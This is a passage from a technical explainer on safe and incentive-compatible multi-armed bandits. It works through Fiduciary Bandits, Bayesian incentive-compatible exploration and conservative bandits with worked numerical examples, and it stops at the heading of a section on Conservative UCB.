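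Bahar and colleagues study the case where all arms have the same two possible rewards, one positive and one negative. A planner who finds the high reward can stop exploring, because no other arm can beat it. With this stopping rule added, SEGB is exactly optimal for every finite horizon above some threshold. The choice of promising arm doesn't affect the speed of exploration, because every lottery with an expected reward of 0 has the same chance of yielding the high reward. If the rewards are 3 and −1, that chance is 1/4.

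For rewards of −1 and H, the proof sets the threshold at K + K(H + 1)/ω, where ω is the gap in long-run welfare between the best policy and the next best. With four arms, H = 3 and ω = 0.1, the threshold is 164 rounds. If the best two policies are nearly equal, the threshold can be very high, although choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

### When the arms can't be ranked

Neither B nor C dominates the other. B's reward is below −2/3 with probability 4/5 and C's never is, but only B can yield 9. If the planner applies the rule anyway, it tries C first, which has the higher mean.

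When A's reward is 3, the planner eventually tests every arm and averages 4.2 under either order, as it did without C. This happens half the time, so it adds 2.1 to long-run welfare. The order matters only in the other half, when A's reward is −1.

- If the planner tries C first, the lottery picks C with probability 2/3. One time in ten C pays 1, and the planner can go on to test B, for an average of 1/5 × 9 + 4/5 × 1 = 2.6. Otherwise it holds the even lottery between A and B, which is worth 1/2 × 1.8 = 0.9. The total is 2/3 × (0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.713.
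- If the planner tries B first, the lottery picks B with probability 1/2. B pays 9 one time in five, which is worth 1.8. Otherwise the planner has a 2/3 chance of testing C, which is worth 0.1 on average. The total is 1/2 × (1.8 + 0.8 × 2/3 × 0.1), or about 0.927.

Long-run welfare is therefore 2.1 + 0.713/2 = 2.457 with C first and 2.1 + 0.927/2 = 2.563 with B first. The planner has only these two lotteries to consider, so no other opening can do better than starting with B. Starting with C has a planning loss of about 0.107 a round, or 107 over 1,000 rounds. Without C, the best safe rule reached 2.55, so a planner who follows the highest-mean rule would be better off if C didn't exist.

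The chance of testing both doubtful arms before A is 1/3 under either order, as the lemma requires. Starting with C raises the chance of testing at least one of them from 1/2 to 2/3. But when the planner tests only one, it learns about C, which is rarely worth choosing.

### An index for one promising arm

Bahar and colleagues conjecture that, without dominance, the best policy uses something like a Gittins index. In the classic bandit problem with discounted rewards, the Gittins index is a score calculated separately for each arm, and always playing the arm with the highest score is optimal. For the case of one promising arm, they propose the score

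P(Xⱼ > 0) × E[best reward available | Xⱼ > 0] / |μⱼ|

for each doubtful arm j, and claim that testing the arms in descending order of score is optimal. The numerator measures what the planner gains if arm j is good, including the access it gives to the remaining arms. The denominator is the shortfall, which determines how hard the arm is to test. B scores 1.8/1 = 1.8, and C scores 0.1 × 2.6/0.5 = 0.52, so the index correctly puts B first.

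The formal statement and its proof define "best reward available" differently. The statement takes the maximum over all the arms, including the promising one, while the proof takes it over only the doubtful arms still untried. The proof's definition makes more sense because the order matters only when the promising arm is bad, so that arm's possible good reward shouldn't affect the ranking.

The difference can change which arm should be tried first. Suppose C yields 1 with probability 3/10 and −8/7 otherwise, which leaves its mean at −0.5. C scores 2.04 if the maximum includes A, which puts it ahead of B, but only 1.56 if A is excluded, which puts it behind. B should go first, because long-run welfare is then 2.59, compared with 2.57 if C goes first.

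Even the proof's version is reliable only for two doubtful arms. The proof takes two neighbours in the order and shows that swapping them helps if the second has the higher score. That would settle the matter if scores were fixed, but they depend on which other arms are still untried. Consider A with three doubtful arms, all with a mean of −1:

- B pays 9 with chance 1/5 and −3.5 otherwise.
- D pays 7 with chance 1/5 and −3 otherwise.
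- E pays 0.2 with chance 3/5 and −2.8 otherwise.

Every lottery with A now has even odds. At the start, E scores 1.83, B scores 1.80 and D scores 1.48, so the index gives the order E, B, D. Recalculating the scores after each failed test doesn't change this order. It yields long-run welfare of 2.995, while the order B, D, E yields 3.015. E scores highest because it is the most likely to be positive, and a positive reward of any size would let the planner test B and D. However, the index doesn't account for the advantage of leaving E until last. A planner who starts with B and finds it bad should test D next, since E then scores only 0.94 against D's 1.40.

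The loss in this example is small, about 0.02 a round, but it is enough to refute the general claim for one promising arm. The main theorem doesn't have this problem because a doubtful arm that dominates another scores at least as high whatever other arms remain, so swapping neighbours always leads to the same order.

### Progress since 2020

No one appears to have published a proof of a general index rule. In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues still assume that the doubtful arms can be ranked. Without that assumption, a planner can still find the best policy by dynamic programming, but this takes exponential time, so it is practical only for small problems.

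The finite-horizon problem is also unsolved in general. In both papers, Bahar and colleagues leave the question of when to stop testing doubtful arms to future work. In 2020 they also mention a difficulty with promising arms that may still be untried after a positive find. SEGB plays each of them once, but with limited time the planner might do better to use them in lotteries with doubtful arms.

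Noisy rewards would require a different decision process, whose state includes the planner's current beliefs about every arm. A promising arm could also lose its slack gradually over many pulls. Bahar and colleagues say that their definition of safety extends easily to this case, but they give no algorithm for it. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) treats noisy rewards with a constraint in every round, but it solves a different problem because it penalizes each play of an unsafe arm. Its best policy therefore settles on a single arm, and a good arm can't balance a bad one in a lottery. The best order for testing noisy arms under a floor on the mixture remains unknown.

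## How much welfare does the floor itself cost?

Even a planner who tries the arms in the best order loses some welfare to the floor. The loss was 1 minute per driver in the three-road example and 0.45 a round with arms A and B, and no safe plan could avoid either loss. *Fiduciary Bandits*, presented by Bahar and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, examines how large this loss can become. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, with a duty to act in another person's interest.

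In this model, each arm's reward is a fixed whole number from 0 to H. The floor is R₁, the reward that the default arm turns out to give. The default is the arm with the highest prior mean, which people would choose without the planner's help. A low R₁ leaves the planner a lot of freedom to explore, while a high R₁ may leave none.

### A floor set by the default arm

In the earlier example from Bahar and colleagues, the default gives any whole number from 0 to 30, the second arm any from 0 to 20 and the third any from 0 to 10, all with equal chances, so the means are 15, 10 and 5. Once the first person has tried the default, the planner's options depend on R₁:

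- If R₁ is 5 or less (6 chances in 31), both alternatives have means at or above the floor. The planner can test each of them alone and learns everything.
- If R₁ is between 6 and 10 (5 chances in 31), the planner can play the second arm alone, but can try the third only in a lottery.
- If R₁ is 11 or more (20 chances in 31), both means are below the floor, and the planner can learn nothing more.

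Suppose R₁ is 8. A lottery that picks the third arm with probability q, and otherwise the second, is safe if 10(1 − q) + 5q ≥ 8, so q can be at most 0.4. The planner should set q to 0.4. If the lottery picks the third arm, the planner can still test the second one later, and long-run welfare averages 11.84. If it picks the second arm first, there is a 9 in 21 chance that the reward is 8 or less, in which case the planner can never safely try the third arm, and long-run welfare averages 11.72. The lottery's expected long-run welfare is therefore 11.77.

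Averaged over every possible value of the default, the best safe rule yields 17.27 a round, compared with 17.53 for a planner with no floor. The floor therefore lowers welfare by 0.26, or about 1.5%. Almost all of this loss comes from cases where the default gives between 11 and 19. In those cases people are already doing fairly well, but the second arm might be better and the planner isn't allowed to try it.

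### How FEE works

The algorithm in *Fiduciary Bandits* is called FEE, for "Fiduciary Explore & Exploit". It assumes that people follow the planner's recommendations, although a variant called IC-FEE handles people who can refuse. FEE has three phases:

1. **Primary exploration.** Play the default and record R₁. Then hold lotteries between untried arms, following a plan that keeps the expected reward of each lottery at R₁ or above. Stop when an arm beats R₁ or no safe lottery remains.
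2. **Secondary exploration.** If an arm has beaten R₁, use it to test the others. Play an untried arm alone if its mean μ is at least R₁. If μ is lower, mix it with the best arm found so far, whose reward is R, and give it probability (R − R₁)/(R − μ). Skip any arm that has no chance of beating R.
3. **Exploitation.** Give everyone else the best arm found, which is the default if nothing has beaten it.

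Bahar and colleagues work through a run with four arms whose means are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The actual rewards, which the planner doesn't know, are 6, 3, 7 and 2. The first arm is the default and gives 6, so the floor is 6. The plan then uses a lottery between the second and fourth arms, in which the fourth has a probability of (15 − 6)/(15 − 5) = 0.9. In this run the lottery picks the second arm, which gives 3. The next lottery is between the third and fourth arms and picks the third, which gives 7.

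The third arm gives 7, only one unit above the floor, but that lets the planner test the fourth arm with probability (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = 1/2 in each round. After two more rounds on average, the planner learns that the fourth arm gives 2, and everyone from then on gets 7 from the third arm.

The planner can compute the plan for the first phase before anyone arrives, using dynamic programming as with a fixed floor. Since the floor isn't known yet, the planner needs a plan for each value it might take. There are about 2^K × H situations, each defined by a set of untried arms and a value of R₁. In each, the planner compares up to about K² pairs of arms and considers up to H + 1 possible rewards for each arm, so the running time is O(2^K K² H²). With K = H = 10 this is about 10 million steps, but with K = 20 and the same H it is about 42 billion. If the alternatives can be ranked by stochastic dominance,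 sorting them by their means is enough, as in the last section.

The first phase takes at most K rounds. In the second, the best arm so far beats the floor by at least 1, because rewards are whole numbers, so each lottery tests a new arm with probability at least 1/H. The two phases together therefore take at most K + KH rounds on average, and each of those rounds loses at most H. When the planner serves n people, average welfare is within

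K(H + 1)H/n

of the best possible under the floor, a gap of order KH²/n. With K = H = 10, the total loss is at most 1,100, which is 0.11 per person if the planner serves 10,000 people. (Bahar and colleagues define asymptotic optimality as a gap that shrinks faster than 1/n, which is more than their proof delivers. The gap does vanish as n grows, which seems to be what they mean.)

This bound covers only planning loss, not the cost of the floor.

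### A ladder of guarantees

To measure that cost, Bahar and colleagues compare four levels of protection:

- **No guarantee.** The planner tests every arm once and then plays the best.
- **Ex-ante individual rationality (EAIR).** The expected reward of the lottery must be at least that of the default, given everything the planner knows. FEE satisfies this condition. Economists call an arrangement individually rational if nobody expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.
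- **Ex-post individual rationality (EPIR).** Every arm that the lottery might pick must meet the floor by itself. Slides for a talk by Bahar and colleagues describe this as individual rationality "with forbidden lotteries".
- **Delegate.** The planner must choose as the person would with the planner's knowledge, which makes it the greedy planner.

Each guarantee is at least as strict as the one before it, so moving down the list never raises long-run welfare. Bahar and colleagues note that in banking or health care a planner may have to act as a delegate.

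The table gives long-run welfare in the three-arm example at each level, along with the paper's worst-case results. In those results, a row's ratio is the welfare in the row above divided by the welfare in that row. The paper claims that, for any K and H, some set of arms makes the ratio at least as large as the formula.

| Guarantee | Welfare in the three-arm example | Worst-case ratio to the row above | Ratio when K = H = 10 |
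|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.53 | – | – |
| EAIR | 17.27 | H(1 − e^(−K/H)) | 6.3 |
| EPIR | 17.26 | (H + 2)/3 × (1 − e^(−(K − 2)/H)) | 2.2 |
| Delegate | 17.24 | H/3 × (1 − e^(−(K − 2)/H)) | 1.8 |

Even the strictest guarantee reduces welfare by less than 2% in the three-arm example, but the loosest one reduces it by more than 80% in the worst case.

### Where the factor of 6.3 comes from

The appendix to *Fiduciary Bandits* constructs the first worst case from K − 1 long shots and a default arm that always gives 1. Each long shot gives H with probability slightly below 1/H and otherwise gives 0, so its mean is slightly below 1.

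Take K = H = 10, and let each of the nine long shots have a mean of 0.99. Since every alternative is below the floor, every mixture that includes one is too. The best safe rule plays the default for ever and gets 1 a round. A planner with no floor tests all nine. The chance that at least one of them gives 10 is about 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, so long-run welfare is about

0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 1 = 6.5.

In general, as the means approach 1, the ratio approaches H(1 − (1 − 1/H)^K). Bahar and colleagues replace this with the simpler and slightly smaller H(1 − e^(−K/H)), which gives 6.3.

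The ratio can never exceed K. The expected reward of the best arm is at most the sum of all K means, and no mean is higher than the default's, so that reward is at most K times the default's mean. A safe planner can always get the default's mean by playing the default in every round. With ten arms and H = 1,000, the same construction gives a ratio of about 9.96, close to the limit of 10.

This loss arises because each long shot's mean is 0.01 below the floor. Testing all nine would lower the total expected reward of the people involved by 0.09, and would raise everyone's later reward from 1 to about 6.5. If each long shot had a mean of exactly 1, the planner could test them all and the ratio would be 1. A regulator could achieve the same result in this example by lowering the floor from 1 to 0.99.

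Bahar and colleagues contrast this with a much milder case, in which every arm is equally likely to give any reward from 0 to H and the default is better only by a negligible amount. With many arms, a planner with no floor finds a reward close to H. Under EAIR, the result depends on the default:

- Half the time, the default gives less than H/2. Every alternative then has a mean above the floor, so the planner can test them all and again finds a reward close to H.
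- The other half of the time, the default gives more than H/2 and no alternative is allowed. Everyone keeps the default, which in these cases averages 3H/4.

The average of the two is 7H/8, so the ratio approaches 8/7, or about 1.14. With fewer arms the planner misses less, and for ten arms their formula gives at most 1.10. Here the floor prevents exploration only when the default is already good, whereas in the worst case it does so while everyone gets a tenth of the highest possible reward.

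### The person who draws the doubtful arm

Under EAIR, some people get an arm that is worse in expectation than the default, like the driver whom a lottery sends down the hill road. When R₁ is 8 in the three-arm example, a person sent to the third arm has an expected reward of only 5, and the planner knows this when it recommends that arm.

This is awkward for Bahar and colleagues, because the person sent to the third arm could ask a question they raise about earlier recommendation systems. They write in *Fiduciary Bandits* that users of those systems might ask why they should trust a recommender that has "every reason to believe" its advice could make them worse off.

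Someone still has to test the third arm under the lottery, but even a planner with no floor sends one person there to learn about it. The lottery compensates that person in advance by first giving them a 60% chance of getting the second arm, which has an expected reward of 10. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* presents the lottery as a way to spread the loss from exploration over many rounds, in contrast to algorithms that devote some rounds to exploring.

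Whether that is enough depends on when the risk is assessed. If nobody knows their place in the queue, unrestricted exploration is also a kind of lottery, and with a large enough population everyone gains from it on average. EAIR doesn't allow averaging over places in the queue, because each person's prospects must meet the floor once they have arrived, but it does allow averaging over the draw that follows. Under EPIR, their prospects must meet the floor after the draw.

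In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery may pick an arm whose expected reward is below the default's. They argue, as they did in 2020, that banning such arms would make the problem trivial, because the planner could never explore them. They call the condition on the lottery a "compromise" that lets the planner learn about doubtful arms only by mixing them with better ones.

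This reply is convincing when the floor is fixed in advance. With arms A and B, for example, a planner under EPIR could never try B. The reply is weaker when the default sets the floor, because the default may turn out badly. In the three-arm example, a planner under EPIR can still test the second arm whenever R₁ is 10 or less, and the third whenever R₁ is 5 or less. Compared with EAIR, EPIR lowers welfare by only 0.016 a round and protects people from draws in which they would expect to lose between 1 and 4. For these arms, the stricter guarantee looks well worth the lost welfare.

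EPIR is also much easier to apply. The best rule is to play the default, discard every arm whose mean is below R₁, and test the rest. The order doesn't matter because testing one arm never changes whether another is allowed, so the planner can't waste slack or fall into the trap described earlier.

In other cases the stricter guarantee greatly reduces welfare. For their second ratio, Bahar and colleagues use a default that usually gives 1 but occasionally gives H, a second arm that always gives 2, and K − 2 long shots with means slightly below 1. With K = H = 10, the default gives 1 with probability 8/9. When it does, an EPIR planner moves everyone to the second arm and never tries a long shot, so the average over both cases is 2.89. An EAIR planner uses the second arm's slack to test all eight long shots, which raises that average to 6.94. If the long shots have a mean of 0.99, each person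 who tests one expects to get only 0.01 less than the default gives.

These figures give a ratio of 2.4, above the 2.2 in the table. However, the published proof's calculation of welfare under EAIR mistakenly leaves out the 8/9 chance that the default gives 1. Correcting this doesn't affect the conclusion for K = H = 10, but when the number of arms is very large and H is still 10, the corrected ratio is about 3.5, below the 4 given by the formula. The example therefore doesn't prove the formula for every K and H, but it shows that the ratio can grow in proportion to H.

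### Worst cases and typical cases

For each ratio, Bahar and colleagues choose the arms to make the loss large, and they don't estimate how often a planner would face such arms. The floor reduces welfare much less in the examples with moderate shortfalls, where the ratio is 1.22 for the three roads, 1.18 for A and B, and 1.02 for the three arms with means of 15, 10 and 5. These examples don't come from real data either, so they show only that the ratio isn't always high.

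The three worst-case ratios also come from different sets of arms, so multiplying them makes no sense. The product of 6.3, 2.2 and 1.8 is about 25, but with ten arms even the move from no guarantee to a delegate can reduce welfare by at most a factor of 10. A greedy planner does at least as well on average as one that always plays the default, so the limit of K applies to it too.

Ratios also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 to every reward in the first worst case changes none of the planner's options, and people still lose about 5.5 a round because of the floor, but the ratio falls from 6.5 to 106.5/101, or about 1.05. The loss per person is usually more informative for someone deciding whether to have a floor.

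In the worst case for a delegate, the default gives 0 or 2 with equal chance, a second arm always gives 1, and the rest are long shots with means slightly below 1. When the default gives 0, an EPIR planner is allowed to test every arm, but a greedy planner moves to the second arm and stays there. With K = H = 10, their average rewards are 4.06 and 1.5 respectively. This gap depends on the second arm, because without it the greedy planner would have tried the long shots one after another until one succeeded.

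Greedy learners can do well when they have many arms. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compares a greedy learner with UCB, a standard algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain arms. When enough arms are nearly optimal, the greedy learner quickly settles on one of them while UCB is still exploring. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) bounds the expected regret of a greedy algorithm called Seq-Greedy. In one case, the bound over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when there are more than √T arms. With 10,000 rounds and more than 100 arms, that is roughly 100 in total, or 0.01 a round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

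Both papers assume noisy rewards and no safety floor, so their results don't carry over directly to the ladder. But in their models, extra arms make it easier for a greedy learner to find a good one, whereas in the worst cases above, each extra long shot is another opportunity the planner has to pass up.

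## Whose information should the floor be judged by?

FEE works only if people take the arm that the lottery picks for them, but drivers and patients can refuse. A planner who can't give orders has to make each recommendation worth following. People judge whether it is by what they know, which is usually much less than the planner knows. Economists call this problem incentivised exploration.

In the standard model, people arrive one at a time, and each takes one arm, receives its reward and leaves for good. They know the prior, the planner's method and their own place in the queue, but not what happened to anyone before them. The planner pays nobody. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, call a planner's method Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if, for every round t and every arm i that the planner might recommend,

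E[μᵢ | planner recommends i in round t] ≥ E[μⱼ | planner recommends i in round t] for every arm j,

where μᵢ is the true mean reward of arm i and everyone earlier followed the planner's advice. This is the incentive-compatibility condition from the first section, written as a formula.

### A test worth agreeing to

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives a small example that can be restated with roads by multiplying the rewards by ten. The main road saves between 0 and 10 minutes, with every value equally likely. The back road saves 10 minutes with probability 1/10 and otherwise saves nothing. Each road's saving stays the same in every round, and the mean saving is 5 minutes for the main road and 1 minute for the back road.

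The first driver takes the main road, because no one knows anything yet. What the planner tells the second driver depends on how much the main road saved:

- If it saved less than 1 minute, which happens one time in ten, the back road is the better bet. The planner recommends it for the driver's own benefit, and the driver gains 0.5 minutes on average.
- If it saved more than 1 minute, the main road is better. The planner still recommends the back road with a small probability p, in order to learn about it, and the driver then loses 4.5 minutes on average.

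The driver hears only "take the back road" and can't tell which case applies. The advice is worth following if the possible gain covers the possible loss, so that

0.1 × 0.5 ≥ 0.9 × p × 4.5,

which means that p can be at most 1/81.

The planner can run the test because its own information makes its advice useful to the second driver. If it never experimented, the second driver would save 5.05 minutes on average. With p at 1/81, the average falls to 5, which is what the driver would save by ignoring the app. A higher p would make following the advice worse, on average, than ignoring it.

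If the main road always saved at least 2 minutes, no driver would agree to try the back road, because nothing the planner could have seen would make it the better choice. Mansour and colleagues therefore assume that enough pulls of the default arm can make the other arm look better. They prove that without this condition, a planner whose advice must always be strictly better than the alternative can never get anyone to try the other arm.

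### The best policy for two arms

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) introduced this model in *Implementing the Wisdom of the Crowd* and found the optimal policy for two arms with fixed rewards. Cohen and Mansour (2019) describe and extend that policy in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*. Each person is assigned a range of rewards and tests the second arm only if the default arm's reward falls in that range. Earlier people get the lower ranges, because testing gives up the least reward when the default is poor.

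This is much more efficient than testing at random. The second driver can test the back road whenever the main road saves between 1 and 2 minutes, which happens with probability 1/10. With p at 1/81, the probability of a test was only 1/90, because many of the random tests would have fallen on days when the main road was very good.

Later drivers will accept tests with a larger expected loss, because by then the planner may have found that the back road saves 10 minutes, and a driver who ignores the advice risks missing that saving. Cohen and Mansour's equations give the following schedule for the two roads.

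| Driver | Tests the back road if the main road saves | Loss the planner expects, on average | Share of back-road recommendations that are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 to 2.0 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 2.0 to 3.1 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 85% |
| 4 | 3.1 to 4.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 76% |
| 8 | 6.7 to 7.4 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 52% |
| 12 | 9.4 to 9.9 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 38% |

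After the thirteenth driver, the planner knows both roads, and every later driver gets the better one. The third driver should follow the advice even though it is a test 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, the back road saves 10 minutes and the main road saves less than 2, which offsets the smaller losses from the tests.

The schedule assumes that many drivers are still to come. If the main road saves 9.7 minutes, a driver who tests loses an expected 8.7 minutes, and each later driver gains an average of only 0.03 minutes. The test therefore raises total welfare only if at least 290 drivers follow.

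### Several arms

Cohen and Mansour find the optimal policy for any number of arms under narrow assumptions. Rewards must be fixed and independent, the default must give −1, 0 or 1, and every other arm must give −1 or 1. The queue must also be long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. In the hard case, the default gives 0 and all the other arms have negative means. A planner with a floor at the default's reward would then have to stop exploring, because no mixture of the untried arms has a mean as high as 0.

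A BIC planner can continue, because people don't know that the default gave 0. A recommendation of the second arm could also mean that the default gave −1, in which case the second arm is better. Suppose the default's three possible rewards are equally likely and the second arm gives 1 with probability 1/10. When the default gives 0, the second person tests the second arm with probability 1/4, and someone has tested it by the fifth person.

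The optimal policy tests the arms in order of their prior means and finishes each one before starting the next. To do this, the planner draws one random number at the start and uses it to decide who tests each arm. With separate draws, the planner might pick the same person for two arms or reach a worse arm too early. This policy also finishes exploring as quickly as any BIC policy can. Cohen and Mansour extend it to a default with a continuous range of rewards, but the other arms still have only two possible values.

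### Noisy rewards and the price of persuasion

Mansour and colleagues allow noisy rewards and much more general priors. They show how to turn any bandit algorithm into a BIC one, rather than looking for the exact optimum. The planner first collects some samples of every arm, then divides the queue into phases of L people. In each phase, one person is chosen at random, without anyone knowing who, to get the arm that the original algorithm would play. Everyone else gets the arm that looks best.

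For two arms, they calculate how long the phases of the sampling stage must be. Apart from a minimum number of samples, L must be at least

1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / G,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the prior means, and G is the average gain from switching to the second arm when samples of the default make it look better, counting all other cases as zero. For the two roads, the difference in means is 4 and G is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so L is 81. This matches the limit on p. If the back road had only a 1% chance of saving 10 minutes, L would be 9,801.

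The conversion multiplies Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over the prior, by at most a factor that doesn't grow with the number of people. This factor depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large, even with two arms, if people are hard to persuade. In some examples it grows exponentially with the number of arms.

Mansour and colleagues also give a specific algorithm that needs only limited knowledge of the prior. With m arms and T people, its regret for any given set of true means is at most

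c(prior) + c₀ × min( (m/Δ) log T, √(m T log T) ),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arm, c₀ is a fixed number and c(prior) depends only on the prior. Ordinary bandit algorithms have a similar bound without the first term. Persuasion therefore adds a start-up cost, but doesn't change how regret grows in the long run. Kremer, Mansour and Perry's earlier result for noisy rewards had regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a million people and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that exponential growth in the number of arms is an unavoidable price of incentive compatibility.

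### The same advice under two floors

Suppose the main road saves 9.7 minutes and the planner sends the twelfth driver down the untested back road. The driver, who knows only the recommendation and the method, expects either road to save about 6.6 minutes, so the advice is acceptable on the driver's information. The planner knows the main road's saving and expects the back road to save 1 minute, so on the planner's information the recommendation is 8.7 minutes below a floor set at the default's reward.

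That floor would allow a test only if the main road saved 1 minute or less, so long-run welfare would be about 5.1 minutes per driver. The BIC planner eventually learns everything and reaches 5.5. On average, the tests that the floor forbids lose one driver about 4 minutes in total and save every later driver 0.4 minutes, so the savings make up for the loss after ten drivers. This is the main argument for using information that users lack.

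Mansour and colleagues also see BIC as a form of fairness, because nobody expects to do worse than by ignoring the planner and taking the default. They compare it with paying volunteers, which can distort an experiment by attracting unusual people. In a medical trial, for example, payment may appeal more to poorer patients, and money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome. As they understand it, informed consent rules don't require researchers to reveal clinical results during a trial. Revealing them could bias doctors and patients. They call their medical application highly idealised.

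As mentioned in the last section, Bahar and colleagues doubt that people would trust such a planner. A defender could reply that the method is public, so people have in effect accepted a lottery. But in the model of Mansour and colleagues, this requires that people trust the planner to follow its stated method, care only about average rewards, and either trust or can check that the advice is worth following. A real driver who learned that 85% of such recommendations were tests might well refuse to follow one, even though the averages balance.

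The model also leaves out the long-term effects of losing trust, because each person appears only once. Waze's drivers come back every day, and a driver who discovers that the app had data showing a much faster road may stop using the app. The planner could also face liability after a bad outcome, because its own records would show that it expected the recommended arm to be worse.

BIC doesn't require the planner to have good motives either. Mansour and colleagues note that their conversion also works for a vendor who prefers to sell expensive products, or for a planner who wants to study the worst arms in detail. Users' ignorance limits how often the planner can do this, but not how much any one person may lose by the planner's own estimate. BIC explains why people would cooperate, but it is a weak safety guarantee. That may be acceptable when the stakes are a few minutes of driving, but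 the case for judging the floor by the planner's information is much stronger for a medical treatment.

Relying on users' ignorance also doesn't remove the worst losses from the last section. In the example with a ratio of 6.3, users know in advance that every long shot is worse on average than the default, so they would refuse one whatever the planner said.

### Meeting both conditions

A planner who respects the floor on its own information still has to persuade people, because the lottery may pick an arm they wouldn't choose. Bahar and colleagues solve this with IC-FEE, which combines FEE with the phases of Mansour and colleagues. It assumes that every arm has some chance of giving less than the mean of any arm ranked below it, since otherwise nobody would agree to try the lower-ranked arm. With K arms, it works as follows:

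1. The first person gets the default, which gives R₁.
2. If R₁ is below the mean of every other arm, the next K − 1 people each get the arm that looks best at the time. Otherwise they all get the default.
3. The planner divides the rest of the queue into phases of B people. While FEE is still exploring, one person in each phase, chosen at random, gets FEE's next recommendation.
4. The others in the phase get the arm that looks best if the planner has found one that beats R₁. If it hasn't, they get the default.
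5. Once FEE has finished exploring, everyone gets the best arm found.

The fourth step does not give everyone else an untried arm, even if that arm's mean is higher than the default's reward, because doing so would waste the arm's slack, as opening with arm A alone did. Earlier BIC methods could give everyone else the arm that looked best because they didn't have to meet a floor judged by the planner's information.

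The phase length is

B = ⌈H/(ξγ)⌉ + 1,

where H is the highest possible reward and the outer brackets mean rounding up. The numbers ξ and γ describe how easily an arm can turn out to be the best choice. For every arm, there must be a probability of more than γ that all the others give less than its mean by more than ξ. In the three-arm example with means of 15, 10 and 5, the third arm is the hardest to justify. The chance that both other arms give 3 or less, at least 2 below its mean, is about 2.5%. With H = 30, this leads to phases of 612 people, only one of whom explores.

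For n people, average welfare is within order

KH³/(nξγ)

of the best possible under the planner's floor. The gap vanishes as n grows, so persuading people costs nothing in the long run. It can take a very long queue, however. In the three-arm example the bound is about 610 times the one for FEE. With a million people, and ignoring constant factors, it is 1.6 per person for IC-FEE and 0.003 for FEE. These are upper bounds, and actual losses may be much smaller.

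If people don't know their place in the queue and enough of them arrive, FEE needs no phases. Most people come after exploration has ended, so a recommendation is very likely to be sincere. For the three-arm example, the number of people that Bahar and colleagues prove sufficient is about 93 million, which shows how loose such guarantees can be.

### Users with other sources of information

All these methods assume that the planner knows everything its users know. Chakarov and colleagues allow for users who know something the planner doesn't. For example, a driver may have heard a traffic report, and a diner may have a friend who has tried the restaurant.

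In one of their examples, again multiplied by ten, the back road has a 40% chance of saving 10 minutes, and half of all drivers privately learn what happened to everyone before them. If the main road saves more than 4 minutes, an informed driver will refuse to test the back road. The planner can't tell who is informed, so if its advice must suit every possible driver, it never tests the back road in these cases, and drivers lose an average of 0.7 minutes each for ever.

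Chakarov and colleagues therefore stop requiring that everyone follow the advice. They assume only that people avoid dominated arms. An arm is dominated if some other arm does at least as well in every situation consistent with what the person knows, and better in at least one. The planner can then keep recommending the back road until an uninformed driver accepts, which takes two attempts on average once such drivers find the advice credible. But no policy works if every driver sees the full history, because everyone then takes the main road when it saves more than 4 minutes, just as a greedy planner would advise.

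They also examine what happens when people are indifferent. At p = 1/81, the second driver gains nothing by following the advice, and earlier models assume that such a driver follows it anyway. Any smaller p removes the indifference, because the driver then strictly prefers to follow the advice. Indifference can't always be removed this way. If one arm always gives 1/2 and another is equally likely to give anything from 0 to 1, the first person has no reason to prefer either. Someone later in the queue may not know how that person chose and has no probabilities for the choice, so they can't do the usual Bayesian calculation.

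The planner can still get the second arm tested by sending a number instead of a recommendation. If the first person tried the uncertain arm, the planner sends the reward. If not, it sends a random number above 1/2. A number above 1/2 is never evidence against the uncertain arm and may be evidence for it, so the next person tries it. People know the planner does this, but it is sending an invented number that looks like a real result, so the objection about trust is especially strong here.

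Giving people more freedom doesn't always help. Chakarov and colleagues construct a case with two possible priors in which the planner learns everything if people follow any reasonable advice, but if people may choose any undominated arm, they can keep choosing the same one forever. In another case, exploration fails because people won't switch arms for a very small gain.

Private information affects the two floors differently. A user who learns more may no longer find the planner's advice acceptable, while a lottery that meets the floor on the planner's information still meets it. But the user can wait to see which arm is drawn and refuse a bad one. In the three-arm example, someone who knows that the default gives 8 will refuse the third arm, whose mean is 5. The phases of IC-FEE can't hide the test from that person, even though the lottery that chose the arm was safe.

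## What changes if good rounds may pay for bad ones?

Unlike the floors in the last four sections, the one that Wu and colleagues study applies to the running total. In their model rewards are noisy and the learner has no prior. One arm, the default, has been in use for so long that the learner already knows its mean reward, μ₀. All means lie between 0 and 1. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

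μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where aₛ is the arm played in round s, μ(a) is the true mean of arm a, and α is the fraction of the default's earnings that the learner may put at risk. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

### Saving up for a trial

Suppose the default's mean is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.45 in every round, while each pull of the default earns 0.5, adding 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 out of the budget, so the learner needs nine default pulls before it can try one, just as the company with the website needed nine ordinary days before its test.

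Most trials use less of the budget than this. An arm with a mean of 0.4 takes out only 0.05, and an arm with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15. But the learner doesn't know an arm's mean before trying it, so it has to assume the worst case. Each worst-case trial requires (1 − α)/α default pulls, whatever the default's mean, which comes to 99 when α is 0.01.

### How Conservative UCB keeps its accounts

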